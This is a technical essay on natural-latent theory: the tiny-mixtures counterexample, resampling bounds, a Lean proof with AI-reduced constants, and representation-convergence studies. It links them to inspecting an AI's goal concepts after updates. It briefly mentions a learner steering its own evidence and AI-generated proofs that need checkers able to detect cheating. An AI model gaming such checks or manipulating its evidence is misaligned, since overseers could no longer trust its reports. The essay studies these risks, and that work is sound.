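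However, learners can share a concept that isn't natural, perhaps because they learned the same convention from the same texts, so convergence alone doesn't show that a concept meets either condition. The evidence is also strongest for objects and physical quantities, whereas many of the goals we would want to give an AI system concern things like happiness, health or fairness. Researchers often measure these with short questionnaires, where Peeters's doubts apply, and people who agree about all the measurements may still disagree about what each word should cover. Temperature seems likely to be close to natural, and happiness much less likely, at least over the observables anyone currently collects. More kinds of evidence about happiness might narrow the range of readings, but only if they all concern the same thing.

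## The counterexample of two learners who almost agree

The uniqueness theorem assumes that both learners make exactly the same predictions about the observables. A learner that improves will usually break this assumption, because its predictions change. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that a slight change in a learner's predictions can greatly change its natural latents.

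### A channel that copies or ignores its input

Their example is a channel that carries a million bits. The input is $X_1$, the output is $X_2$, and every input is equally likely. The channel might copy its input perfectly, or it might be broken and produce random output that has nothing to do with the input. Alice is almost certain that it copies, and gives the other possibility a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and gives copying a probability of $2^{-50}$:

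$$P_{\text{Alice}}=(1-2^{-50})\,P_{\text{copy}}+2^{-50}P_{\text{broken}},$$

$$P_{\text{Bob}}=2^{-50}P_{\text{copy}}+(1-2^{-50})\,P_{\text{broken}}.$$

Alice expects the output to match the input, and Bob expects a mismatch. Bob gives each matching pair about $2^{-50}$ times the probability that Alice does, and the same ratio holds in reverse for mismatched pairs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is therefore about 50 bits in either direction.

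| Learner | Natural latent | Mediation error (bits) | Largest redundancy error (bits) | Information in the latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | The message, $X_1$ | 0 | about $10^{-9}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Bob | A constant | about $10^{-9}$ | 0 | 0 |

Alice's latent is the message itself. The output reveals the message unless the channel is broken, in which case all million bits remain unknown. Since she gives that a probability of $2^{-50}$, the average uncertainty is about a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant, because he expects almost no agreement between the message and the output. If the channel copies, his latent leaves a million bits of agreement unexplained, but this also averages about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore extremely good approximations, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

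If the channel carries $N$ bits and each learner assigns probability $2^{-M}$ to the other's hypothesis, the errors are about $N/2^M$, the divergence is about $M$, and the latents differ by $N$ bits. With $N=2^{M/2}$, the errors shrink towards zero as $M$ grows, but the gap between the latents grows exponentially, so no bound on the gap proportional to the errors and the divergence can hold.

### One reading that changes the concept

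Very little evidence would bring Alice to Bob's view. A single output bit that differs from its input rules out copying, and she then expects all the remaining output bits to be unrelated to their inputs. Bob reaches even odds after 50 matching bits, and after 100 he is as confident in copying as Alice was.

Something similar could happen in the reservoir. Suppose the two panels are at opposite ends, and each keeps a log of 1,000 daily verdicts. The water is clean half the time, independently from day to day. The system is almost certain that the water mixes freely, so the logs always match, but it gives a one-in-a-million chance to an underwater wall that would make them unrelated. Its natural latent is the water's condition on each of the 1,000 days, with a redundancy error of about 0.001 bits. If the panels then disagree on one day, the system concludes that there is a wall, and the natural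 latent over the two logs becomes a constant.

An inspector would see the concept lose about 1,000 bits after one reading, although the system has only corrected a mistake about the reservoir. As with the corrections for lead and algae, a large change isn't evidence of redefinition, even when it is much larger than the evidence that prompted it. The system also has to decide what "clean" means for a divided reservoir. It might require both ends to be clean, or only the end that people drink from, and the natural latent over the logs can't help it choose.

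The inspector can find out when the theorem has stopped applying. The bound on how much of a redundant latent a mediator can leave unknown needs only one set of probabilities, so the inspector can use the new model's probabilities for both concepts. This works if the old concept was a function of $X_1$, because it then still has a definite meaning in the new model. The important term in the bound is the old concept's redundancy error for the second panel. After the system discovers the wall, this error is about 1,000 bits, so the inspector has no reason to expect the old concept to survive. If the system instead learns that the second panel is wrong 1% of the time, the error is only 0.08 bits for each day's verdict. Any new concept that explains the panels' agreement must then determine the first panel's verdict to within 0.08 bits, and the inspector would need an explanation for any larger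 loss. Wentworth and Lorell mention the related option of assuming that the environment has one true distribution and that both learners look for latents that are natural over it.

### Whether 50 bits is a small difference

One reply is that Alice and Bob are not close to agreeing. Each is nearly certain of something that the other considers almost impossible, and 50 bits is small only compared with a million. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities with their average, can't exceed 1 bit, and for Alice and Bob it is very close to that limit. Wentworth and Lorell accept that Kullback-Leibler divergence may be the wrong measure here, but they are reluctant to give it up because it fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics.

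Kullback-Leibler divergence can also make a harmless change look enormous. Suppose the old model assigned zero probability to the panels disagreeing, and the new one allows for a 1% error rate. The concept barely changes, but the divergence of the new predictions from the old is infinite because the new model gives some probability to an outcome the old one ruled out.

A small absolute divergence does limit how much the redundancy error of a small concept can rise. If the concept has two values and the predictions differ by 0.001 bits, standard inequalities imply that the error can rise by at most about 0.13 bits. For a large concept, the error can rise much more. Suppose a learner was certain that the million-bit channel copies, and now allows a 0.07% chance that it is broken. The old predictions diverge from the new ones by only 0.001 bits, but the redundancy error of the message rises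 from zero to about 700 bits.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in a family of neural networks that includes language models. These networks turn each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and compare it with another list for each possible output. If two such networks give identical probabilities, and their representations are varied enough, then each network's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This is a uniqueness theorem much like the one for natural latents.

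Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result fails if the probabilities are only close in Kullback-Leibler divergence. They build a second network by rearranging the first one's clusters of representations, so that labels that were neighbours end up far apart. Both networks give almost all the probability to the same label and differ only in how they divide the rest. Scaling up the lists of numbers for the outputs can make the divergence arbitrarily small while the representations stay just as different. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that some with similarly good accuracy had quite different representations, apparently for the same reason.

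In the channel example, Alice and Bob disagree about what will probably happen. These networks' predictions differ only for outcomes to which both assign very low probability, so a test that compared ordinary predictions would be even less likely to detect the difference.

A stricter distance restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores that a network calculates before it converts them into probabilities, and prove that networks with close logits have similar representations. Kullback-Leibler divergence limits the logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least $\tau$, with $\tau<1/3$, then

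$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{KL},$$

where $d_{KL}$ is the average divergence, in natural units instead of bits. A language model with 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) must give some token a probability of at most 1 in 50,000, so the factor in front of $d_{KL}$ is at least 23 million. The bound is therefore useless in practice, and replacing Kullback-Leibler with Jensen-Shannon divergence wouldn't improve it much.

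This matters when one network learns by imitating another. In an experiment with images, Nielsen and colleagues trained one student network to match a teacher's probabilities and another to match its logits. A linear readout recovered the images' labelled attributes much better from the student trained on logits. So a system can closely reproduce another's predictions and still lose concepts that an inspector could read from the original.

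However, a stricter distance doesn't help much with discoveries. Alice and Bob are far apart by any such measure, and so are the earlier and later versions of a learner that finds the wall. The guarantee would identify cases where a concept should have stayed the same, but it wouldn't apply to the updates that are hardest to judge.

### When a concept ought to change abruptly

Several commenters doubt that the counterexample is a problem. One imagines neuroscientists with two competing theories of how to predict brain activity. An experiment settles the question, and everyone who reads the resulting paper has to rethink what the brain's parts are. The paper might be short, or readers might only skim its abstract, so the number of bits they read need not match the size of the change in their concepts. Another commenter compares such changes to phase transitions and would be more comfortable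 if they were rare.

The commenters also disagreed about what the result means for communication between humans and AI systems. One thought it showed that minds with mostly similar training data can fail to develop the same concepts. Another replied that Alice's and Bob's beliefs describe very different worlds, and that human experience and a language model's training data probably don't differ in this way. That reply is plausible for two learners who both know a lot about ordinary objects. It is less reassuring for one learner over time, since a capable system may well make discoveries that overturn part of its model.

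*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" in the argument for natural latents. It replies that two learners with different predictions could settle the matter by experiment. With a single learner, the experiment may already have happened, so an inspector could update the old model on the same evidence in the ordinary way and check whether it reaches the new predictions. As long as the learner hadn't steered its own evidence, this would show whether it had a good reason to change its model, but not whether it had a good reason for its new reading of the goal.

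### Keeping a concept for each hypothesis

Another commenter argues that a realistic learner wouldn't look for one latent over a mixture of incompatible hypotheses. People torn between two theories keep a separate set of concepts for each, along with a view about which theory is right.

For the channel, we can write this as a single latent $L$, which records whether the channel copies and, if it does, what the message is. $L$ mediates exactly, because the message determines both ends when the channel copies, and the ends are independent when it is broken. Someone who sees only one end is uncertain about $L$ only because they don't know whether the channel copies. The table gives each latent's largest error, whether in mediation or redundancy, for three levels of confidence that the channel copies.

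| Latent | Almost certain it copies (bits) | Even odds (bits) | Almost certain it is broken (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message, $X_1$ | $10^{-9}$ | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A constant | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $10^{-9}$ |
| $L$ | less than $10^{-13}$ | 1 | less than $10^{-13}$ |

Alice and Bob could both use $L$ and agree completely about what each of its values implies. The problem in the counterexample arises because each is allowed to drop the branch they consider unlikely, which introduces an error of a billionth of a bit.

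This suggests that a goal pointer should define the goal under each hypothesis before anyone finds out which is true. The reservoir system would record in advance what "clean" means if the water mixes and what it means if there is a wall. Finding the wall would change the probability of each hypothesis without changing either definition, so an inspector could treat any change to the definitions as suspicious.

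The rule only covers hypotheses that the learner has already considered. The diamond maximiser that believed in classical atoms, for example, had no branch for nuclear physics. The two conditions also don't determine how the goal should score each branch. $L$ has a value that means "the channel is broken", and a learner could count the corresponding value in the reservoir, "there is a wall", as clean by default. As with the seawater, someone has to decide how to score that case.

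### Concepts that stay natural as the odds change

A theorem from August 2024 offers a way to select concepts like $L$. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers several sets of predictions $P_1,\dots,P_k$ over the same observables, averaged with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$. It proves that if a latent stays natural over the average as the weights vary, then it is natural over each $P_j$ separately. The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property.

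If "remains so" means at every possible set of weights, the proof is immediate, because one such set puts all the weight on $P_j$. Wentworth and Lorell also wanted a version with weaker assumptions. They assume that the errors are at most $\epsilon$ at one set of weights and that, to a first approximation, small changes in the weights don't affect the errors.

For redundancy, even that assumption is unnecessary. The redundancy error over the average is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, none of which can be negative, so the error over $P_j$ is at most $\epsilon/\alpha_j$. This bound is exact in the channel example. Alice's error is a billionth of a bit, and dividing it by her weight of $2^{-50}$ on the broken channel gives a million bits, which is the message's redundancy error if the channel is broken.

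The assumption is too weak for mediation. Suppose two fair bits always match under $P_1$ and never match under $P_2$. They are independent in an equal mixture, so a constant mediates perfectly. Small changes in the weights have no first-order effect, because the error is at its minimum. But under $P_1$ or $P_2$ alone, the constant's mediation error is 1 bit. The published proof relies on the slope at a single set of weights, so its mediation bound can't hold in general. The same assumption supports a weaker bound, $\epsilon+\log_2(1/\alpha_j)$, which equals 1 bit in this example. An inspector can avoid this problem by checking the errors at every set of weights.

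A commenter offers an example from finance, which the post's authors endorsed. A trading firm averages several models of share prices and finds that "market factors" explain how the prices move together. If one of the models generates prices at random, giving it more weight makes the latent stop working. Another commenter imagines a set of images of red objects, 99% of them cars and 1% apples. The natural latent would mostly describe cars, but if it also has to work when most of the images are apples, it can describe only the objects' redness.

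An inspector could test a goal pointer by mixing the learner's old and new predictions and requiring the concept to have small errors at every mixing weight. For the channel, both the message and the constant would fail, and $L$ would pass to within 1 bit. This test is stronger than checking the concept against the current model alone, because it finds concepts that depend on one theory being right. But a learner with good reason to abandon a refuted theory, and any concept that made sense only within it, would fail too. The test is more useful before an update, for choosing goals likely to survive it, than afterwards as evidence of a bad motive.

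### Latents built by resampling

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a general way to construct a latent from a learner's predictions. Each observable gets a new value, drawn from its probabilities given all the others, and the new values together are the latent. With three batches of 500 die rolls, for example, one uses two batches to estimate the die's bias, simulates a replacement for the third, and repeats this for each batch. The simulated rolls preserve what the batches have in common and replace everything else with new noise.

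With at least three observables, the resampled latent is never much worse than the best one. If some latent has a mediation error of $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy errors of at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ (by the looser measure that allows for noisy latents), then the resampled latent's mediation and redundancy errors are each at most $9\epsilon_{\text{med}}+7\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. An inspector who finds large errors in the resampled latent can therefore rule out any very good natural latent over the same observables.

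Resampling also helps with the channel. Alice's resampled latent usually contains two copies of the message, with a $2^{-50}$ chance that noise replaces either copy. Bob's usually contains only noise, with a $2^{-50}$ chance that either half is a true copy of the input or output. The latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the observables, but Alice and Bob agree on what any given value of the latent implies, to within about 100 bits on average.

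In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that something like this holds in general. Let $X'$ be the resampled latent for $n$ observables, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the two learners' predictions. Their argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(X\mid X')\,\big\|\,Q(X\mid X')\big)\Big]\le(n+1)\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The left-hand side can't exceed the divergence between the learners' joint probabilities for $X$ and $X'$. That divergence is $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ for the observables themselves, plus one term for each redrawn value, each of which is at most $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. For the channel, the bound is 150 bits. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables, though one can keep that number small. They expect a better proof would improve it.

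A goal pointer arguably needs agreement about what each value implies, since "clean" should imply the same things about the water before and after an update. But the bound is too loose for simple concepts. When the reservoir system finds the wall, its predictions change by about 20 bits, so the bound allows 60 bits of disagreement. That is small compared with a log of 1,000 days, but a two-valued concept could change completely without exceeding the bound.

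### Comparing descriptions instead of predictions

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) takes another approach, which does not require two learners to agree about probabilities. In its example, a customer points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings the right thing. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that favour the shortest computer programs that reproduce their data. The puzzle is how they can agree on a category of drink after one or two examples.

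The proposed answer defines a natural latent as a string of code, $\Lambda$. Mediation requires $\Lambda$ plus a separate remainder for each drink to be nearly as short as the shortest description of all the drinks. Redundancy requires $\Lambda$ plus one drink's remainder to be nearly as short as the shortest description of that drink alone. If two learners each find such a string for the same data, a short program can compute either string from the other. The learners need the same records of the drinks but not the same predictions. If their programs run on different kinds of computer, the errors grow by the length of the code needed to simulate one computer on the other.

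For the reservoir, the shared data could be the old panels' logs, which stay the same however much the system learns. No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so an inspector would have to approximate it. A reviewer points out that the post doesn't prove such strings exist in any particular case. The learners may also use only background knowledge they share to shorten their descriptions, but an improved system knows things its earlier version didn't.

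The gap in the original theorem was still open in September 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their result isn't always robust if learners only approximately agree about the observables, and that updating on new information could run into this problem. They pointed to the version based on program length as one way around it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* later measured a latent's errors differently, but for one set of predictions rather than two. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives exact results for Gaussian variables and notes that its methods can't handle cases like the channel.

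## Numerical searches and a computer-checked proof on approximate latents

The uniqueness theorem covers only latents that each observable nearly determines. A learned concept may also contain random noise, and two learners can then meet a looser version of both conditions without having isomorphic concepts. This would matter less if every good noisy latent had a noise-free counterpart that was nearly as good, because an inspector could use the counterpart as the reference. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a counterpart always exists, and the attempts to prove this took more than a year.

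### Noise inside a concept

A stochastic natural latent $\Lambda$ over two observables is one for which these three errors are small:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1),\qquad I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2).$$

The first is the mediation error, and the other two are the looser redundancy errors. A deterministic natural latent has the same mediation error, but its redundancy errors are $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$, so any noise in the latent counts as error.

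Including unrelated noise in a latent, such as the rainfall in Honolulu, does not increase the stochastic errors. If two reservoir systems each stored the old verdict along with a separate coin flip, both would have perfect stochastic natural latents, but each latent would leave 1 bit of the other unknown.

The noise is easy to remove here because the verdict alone is an exact natural latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") explains that the noise is also easy to remove whenever a stochastic natural latent is exact. The observables then have the same structure as the old panels, and their common part is a deterministic natural latent.

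Approximate latents are harder because the noise may not be a separate part that one can delete. A commenter on the post gives the example of temperature, which affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two signs go together, but neither sign reveals the exact temperature. Whether the mirror is foggy could serve as a deterministic latent instead, but only if the mirror fogs up at about the same temperature at which goose pimples appear.

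### A bounty and a failed proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most $\epsilon$ guarantees a deterministic one with errors of roughly $\epsilon$. They would have accepted a factor of 2 or 3. The bound had to hold for both large and small errors, and it had to shrink to zero with $\epsilon$, because a deterministic latent with some large error always exists. Four months later they published their own proof, with a factor of 9, and closed the bounty.

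Their proof has two steps. The first replaces $\Lambda$ with a resampled latent, drawn at random from $P(\Lambda\mid X_1)$. This latent depends only on $X_1$ and fresh noise, so one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero. A lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to show that the other errors grow by a factor of at most 9.

The second step improves the resampled latent until no error can fall without another rising. According to the proof, if two values of the improved latent can both occur with the same value of $X_1$, they imply the same probabilities for $X_2$. We can therefore merge them without losing anything. Once all such values are merged, each value of $X_1$ is compatible with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of $X_1$.

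In October 2025, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a mistake in the lemma while trying to improve the constant in the proof. The lemma's proof starts by revealing the latent's value only with a small probability and hiding it otherwise. This scales all the errors down by the same factor, so it seems enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. The proof then replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a geometric distance that is easier to work with.

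That replacement is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and scaling both down doesn't change their ratio. If the true probability of a rare event is twice the approximate one, the divergence is about 13% larger than the geometric formula gives. If it is a thousand times the approximate one, the divergence is about three times the formula's value, however rare the event is.

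Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample had a ratio of more than 10, and they soon found a family of cases in which the ratio has no upper limit. These cases put almost all the probability on one outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and dismissed them as rounding errors. One of the two who found the flaw also spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before starting to doubt the proof.

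Wentworth and Lorell were too pessimistic when they initially thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. The uniqueness theorem doesn't use the lemma, because they state the theorem for deterministic latents from the start. At the end of October, Lorell also proved a version of the lemma for errors measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, in which each of the resampled latent's errors is at most five times the original total. This doesn't settle the original conjecture, because a small Jensen-Shannon divergence can accompany a large Kullback-Leibler divergence.

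### Searching for the worst case

The counterexamples refuted the lemma, but the conjecture could still be true. Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes a search for cases that would refute it. For each pair of observables, they looked for the stochastic latent and the deterministic latent with the smallest total errors and compared the two totals. Among observables with two values each, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one.

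We can reconstruct the worst case without the random digits, using two reservoir panels that each show "clean" half the time and disagree 11% of the time.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 1 (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 2 (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1's verdict | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whether both panels show clean | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
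| Noisy compromise | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

When the panels agree, the noisy compromise matches their verdict 95% of the time and is the opposite otherwise. When they disagree, it takes either verdict with equal probability. The table gives its redundancy errors by the looser measure; by the strict one, each would be 0.47 bits. Its total error in the table is 0.275 bits. No deterministic latent has a total below 0.5 bits, which is 1.82 times as much.

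For symmetric panels like these, Harwood and Gillen have most of a proof. They derived a formula for the best noisy latent and showed that any small change to it makes the total worse, but they haven't ruled out a better latent that is very different. For observables with three values each, the largest ratios they found were around 1.79, excluding a few higher ones where the program had got stuck on a latent that wasn't the best available.

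A search can therefore overestimate the ratio if it misses the best deterministic latent. During the bounty, one contributor reported a case in which the largest deterministic error was more than five times the largest stochastic one, but trying one more deterministic latent reduced the ratio to about 2.5. A search can also underestimate the ratio if it misses the best stochastic latent or the worst pair of observables. This seems to have happened here, since another contributor later showed that the constant must be at least 1.948.

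Harwood and Gillen also looked for a general proof. A deterministic latent can always copy $X_1$, copy $X_2$ or be constant, so the lowest deterministic total error is at most the smallest of $H(X_1\mid X_2)$, $H(X_2\mid X_1)$ and $I(X_1;X_2)$. The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than that, but a commenter pointed out that some can. For example, the old panels share a verdict and each has a private digit, so all three quantities are 1 bit, while the verdict itself is a latent with no error.

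Another approach used the fact that one can often build a noisy latent by choosing at random between deterministic ones. The standard inequality for such mixtures gives an upper bound on the redundancy errors, but the conjecture needs a lower bound.

Harwood and Gillen considered their searches moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They thought an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two, and it was settled in seven months.

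### A proof in Lean

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. He had spent about a month experimenting with ways to use AI language models to write and prove formal statements. The theorem is that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values,

$$\min_{\Gamma}\big[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\big]\le C\,\min_{\Lambda}\big[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\big],$$

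where $\Gamma$ can be any function of the observables and $\Lambda$ any latent. Lorell proved it with $C=1771$. He didn't write out the argument in ordinary prose because he considered it too ugly.

A successful check in Lean shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless Lean has a bug, but not that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also examines a large collection of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

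Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change a written proof's meaning when translating it into Lean, so a successful check doesn't show that the written proof was correct. This isn't a problem for Lorell's theorem, which has no written proof to confirm.

There is good evidence that the formal statement, which is the part that needs checking, is right. Before Lorell's post appeared, another researcher had independently written a formal version of the conjecture without using AI. Lorell's proof also proves that version, with a little extra code to connect the two. The proof also passed a stricter checking program that is better at detecting attempts to cheat. By contrast, the August 2025 proof was wrong, even though it was readable and had convinced several people who worked through it carefully.

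Other people then lowered the constant, largely by giving the problem to AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable got it down to 698, and a later Lean proof reduced it to 96. Together with the lower bound, this puts the best possible constant between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5. He would like a proof with a nearly optimal constant because it would probably explain why the theorem is true, whereas a proof with a loose constant may work for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the problem.

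Another contributor, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT 5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number. The extension covers both natural latents and weak natural latents, which one can still recover when any single observable is left out.

### What a smaller constant would guarantee

The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is useful to an inspector. Suppose a noisy concept has a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits.

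| Constant | Guaranteed limit on the deterministic error (bits) | Stochastic error needed to guarantee 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 1.77 | 0.00006 |
| 698 | 0.70 | 0.00014 |
| 96 | 0.096 | 0.001 |
| 2, if the true value is close to this | 0.002 | 0.05 |

A limit of 1.77 bits is useless for a one-bit concept such as the old verdict, because a constant has a total error of only 1 bit. A limit of 0.70 bits isn't much better. With a limit of 0.096 bits, someone who sees only one panel can guess the deterministic latent and be wrong less than 5% of the time.

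The deterministic latent $\Gamma$ also has to be closely related to the noisy concept $\Lambda$. Since a mediator determines anything redundant, $\Lambda$ determines $\Gamma$ to within 0.097 bits if the constant is 96. The rest of $\Lambda$ contains little information about the observables, because

$$I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2\mid\Gamma)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1),$$

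which is also at most 0.097 bits. So if two learners make the same predictions and both have stochastic latents this good, both latents contain nearly all of the same $\Gamma$, and almost everything else in them is noise. This restores most of the uniqueness that the noise took away. The latents may not be isomorphic, but they can differ only slightly in the information they carry about the observables.

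But real concepts will often have errors much larger than 0.001 bits. If the panels disagree 1% of the time, the hidden bit that explains their agreement has a total stochastic error of 0.07 bits. Even with a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 6.7 bits. Direct calculation shows that panel 1's verdict has a total error of 0.08 bits.

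Direct calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger concepts. To be sure of finding the best deterministic latent, an inspector would have to consider every way of grouping the possible pairs of readings. There are 15 ways if each observable has two values, 21,147 if each has three and more than 10 billion if each has four. The theorem could help most with these larger concepts, but its current proof doesn't give a method for constructing $\Gamma$. Lorell hopes to find a proof that does.

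### Limiting the errors separately

The theorem limits only the total error. One researcher wanted a stronger version, in which $\Gamma$ mediates at least as well as $\Lambda$ and only the redundancy errors can grow. Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's models, found a counterexample to this stronger version.

The panels that disagree 11% of the time illustrate this. Let $\Lambda$ show panel 1's verdict 1% of the time, at random, and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, slightly too high to match $\Lambda$. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that total at least 0.5 bits, 100 times those of $\Lambda$. This factor would grow if $\Lambda$ showed the verdict less often, so no fixed factor is large enough. The noisy latent does better because it can switch at random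 between copying the panel and staying blank, while a deterministic latent can only do one or the other.

This example also contradicts the second step of the August 2025 proof. $\Lambda$ depends only on panel 1 and noise, so one of its redundancy errors is zero, as that step requires. The step would then give a function of panel 1's verdict with no error larger than the corresponding error for $\Lambda$. But apart from relabelling, the only functions of the verdict are the verdict itself and a constant, and each makes one of the errors larger. Repairing the resampling lemma alone would therefore not have saved the proof.

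The stronger version fails by a small margin in this case. If $\Gamma$ could have a mediation error 0.005 bits higher than that of $\Lambda$, a constant would qualify and have no redundancy error. An inspector who replaces a noisy concept with a deterministic one should therefore allow the mediation error to rise a little, or set a tolerance for the total.

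## Measurements of shared concepts in trained networks

Whether trained networks have natural latents is an empirical question, but no published study seems to have measured the mediation and redundancy errors of a concept inside one. Most experiments test the looser idea that separately trained networks end up with similar representations. Others test whether the tools for finding concepts in a network give consistent and correct results.

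### Neighbours among pictures and captions

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten images. More capable language models had more matches.

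The overlap is small, though. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured it at 13.5% for one pair of networks, where chance would give about 1%. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.8%. The closest match to a photo of a car might be any vehicle in a small collection, but in a large one the vision network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car.

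The networks still agree about broad categories. If the number of neighbours is always 1% of the collection, the overlap stays about the same as the collection grows. Longer captions help only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher reasoning scores no longer match vision networks better.

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks score higher by chance on some measures. Deeper networks also get higher scores by chance, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers and deeper networks have more layers to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, recalculated the best match each time,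 and counted only the similarity above what shuffled captions would normally produce.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score that compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but found little evidence of convergence on the whole pattern of similarities.

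You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale, because only CKA depends on distances. They compared models by the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and found that more capable models agree more about these links too. The trend flattened when they also required the links' lengths to match.

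In reply, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up about 88% of the links the models share, so this global measure mostly repeats a local one. They also show that searching for the best layer can cause the correction for chance to erase a trend. At fixed layers, the corrected CKA scores kept the direction of their trend, so whether models converge on the overall layout is still an open question.

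Shi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in overlap to the size of the collection, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger one. But Koepke and colleagues found that overlap in the larger collections was still 35% to 62% for pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks. The fall therefore seems to reflect a real difference between images and text at a fine scale.

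### High similarity without isomorphism

These scores measure geometry, while the uniqueness theorem is about information. If $X$ and $Y$ list two networks' representations of the same inputs, one row per input and with each column's average subtracted, the linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a network represents each input by 100 independent numbers with equal variance, and one of them is the concept that a goal points to. The table compares it with two other networks.

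| Second network | CKA with the first | Has the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers, except that the concept is missing | 0.995 | no |
| Same numbers, with one of them at ten times the scale | 0.20 | yes |

An inspector who relied on CKA would get both comparisons wrong. The first gives an almost perfect score even though the concept is gone. In the second, the two representations are isomorphic but the score is low.

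The caption experiments also differ from the theorem's setting, in which both learners have the same observables, because one network has only the images and the other only the captions. If we treat an image and its caption as two observables of the same scene, the results are mostly evidence about redundancy. They suggest that we can recover broad categories from either observable, and fine details less often. They don't show whether those categories explain everything that images and captions have in common, as mediation requires.

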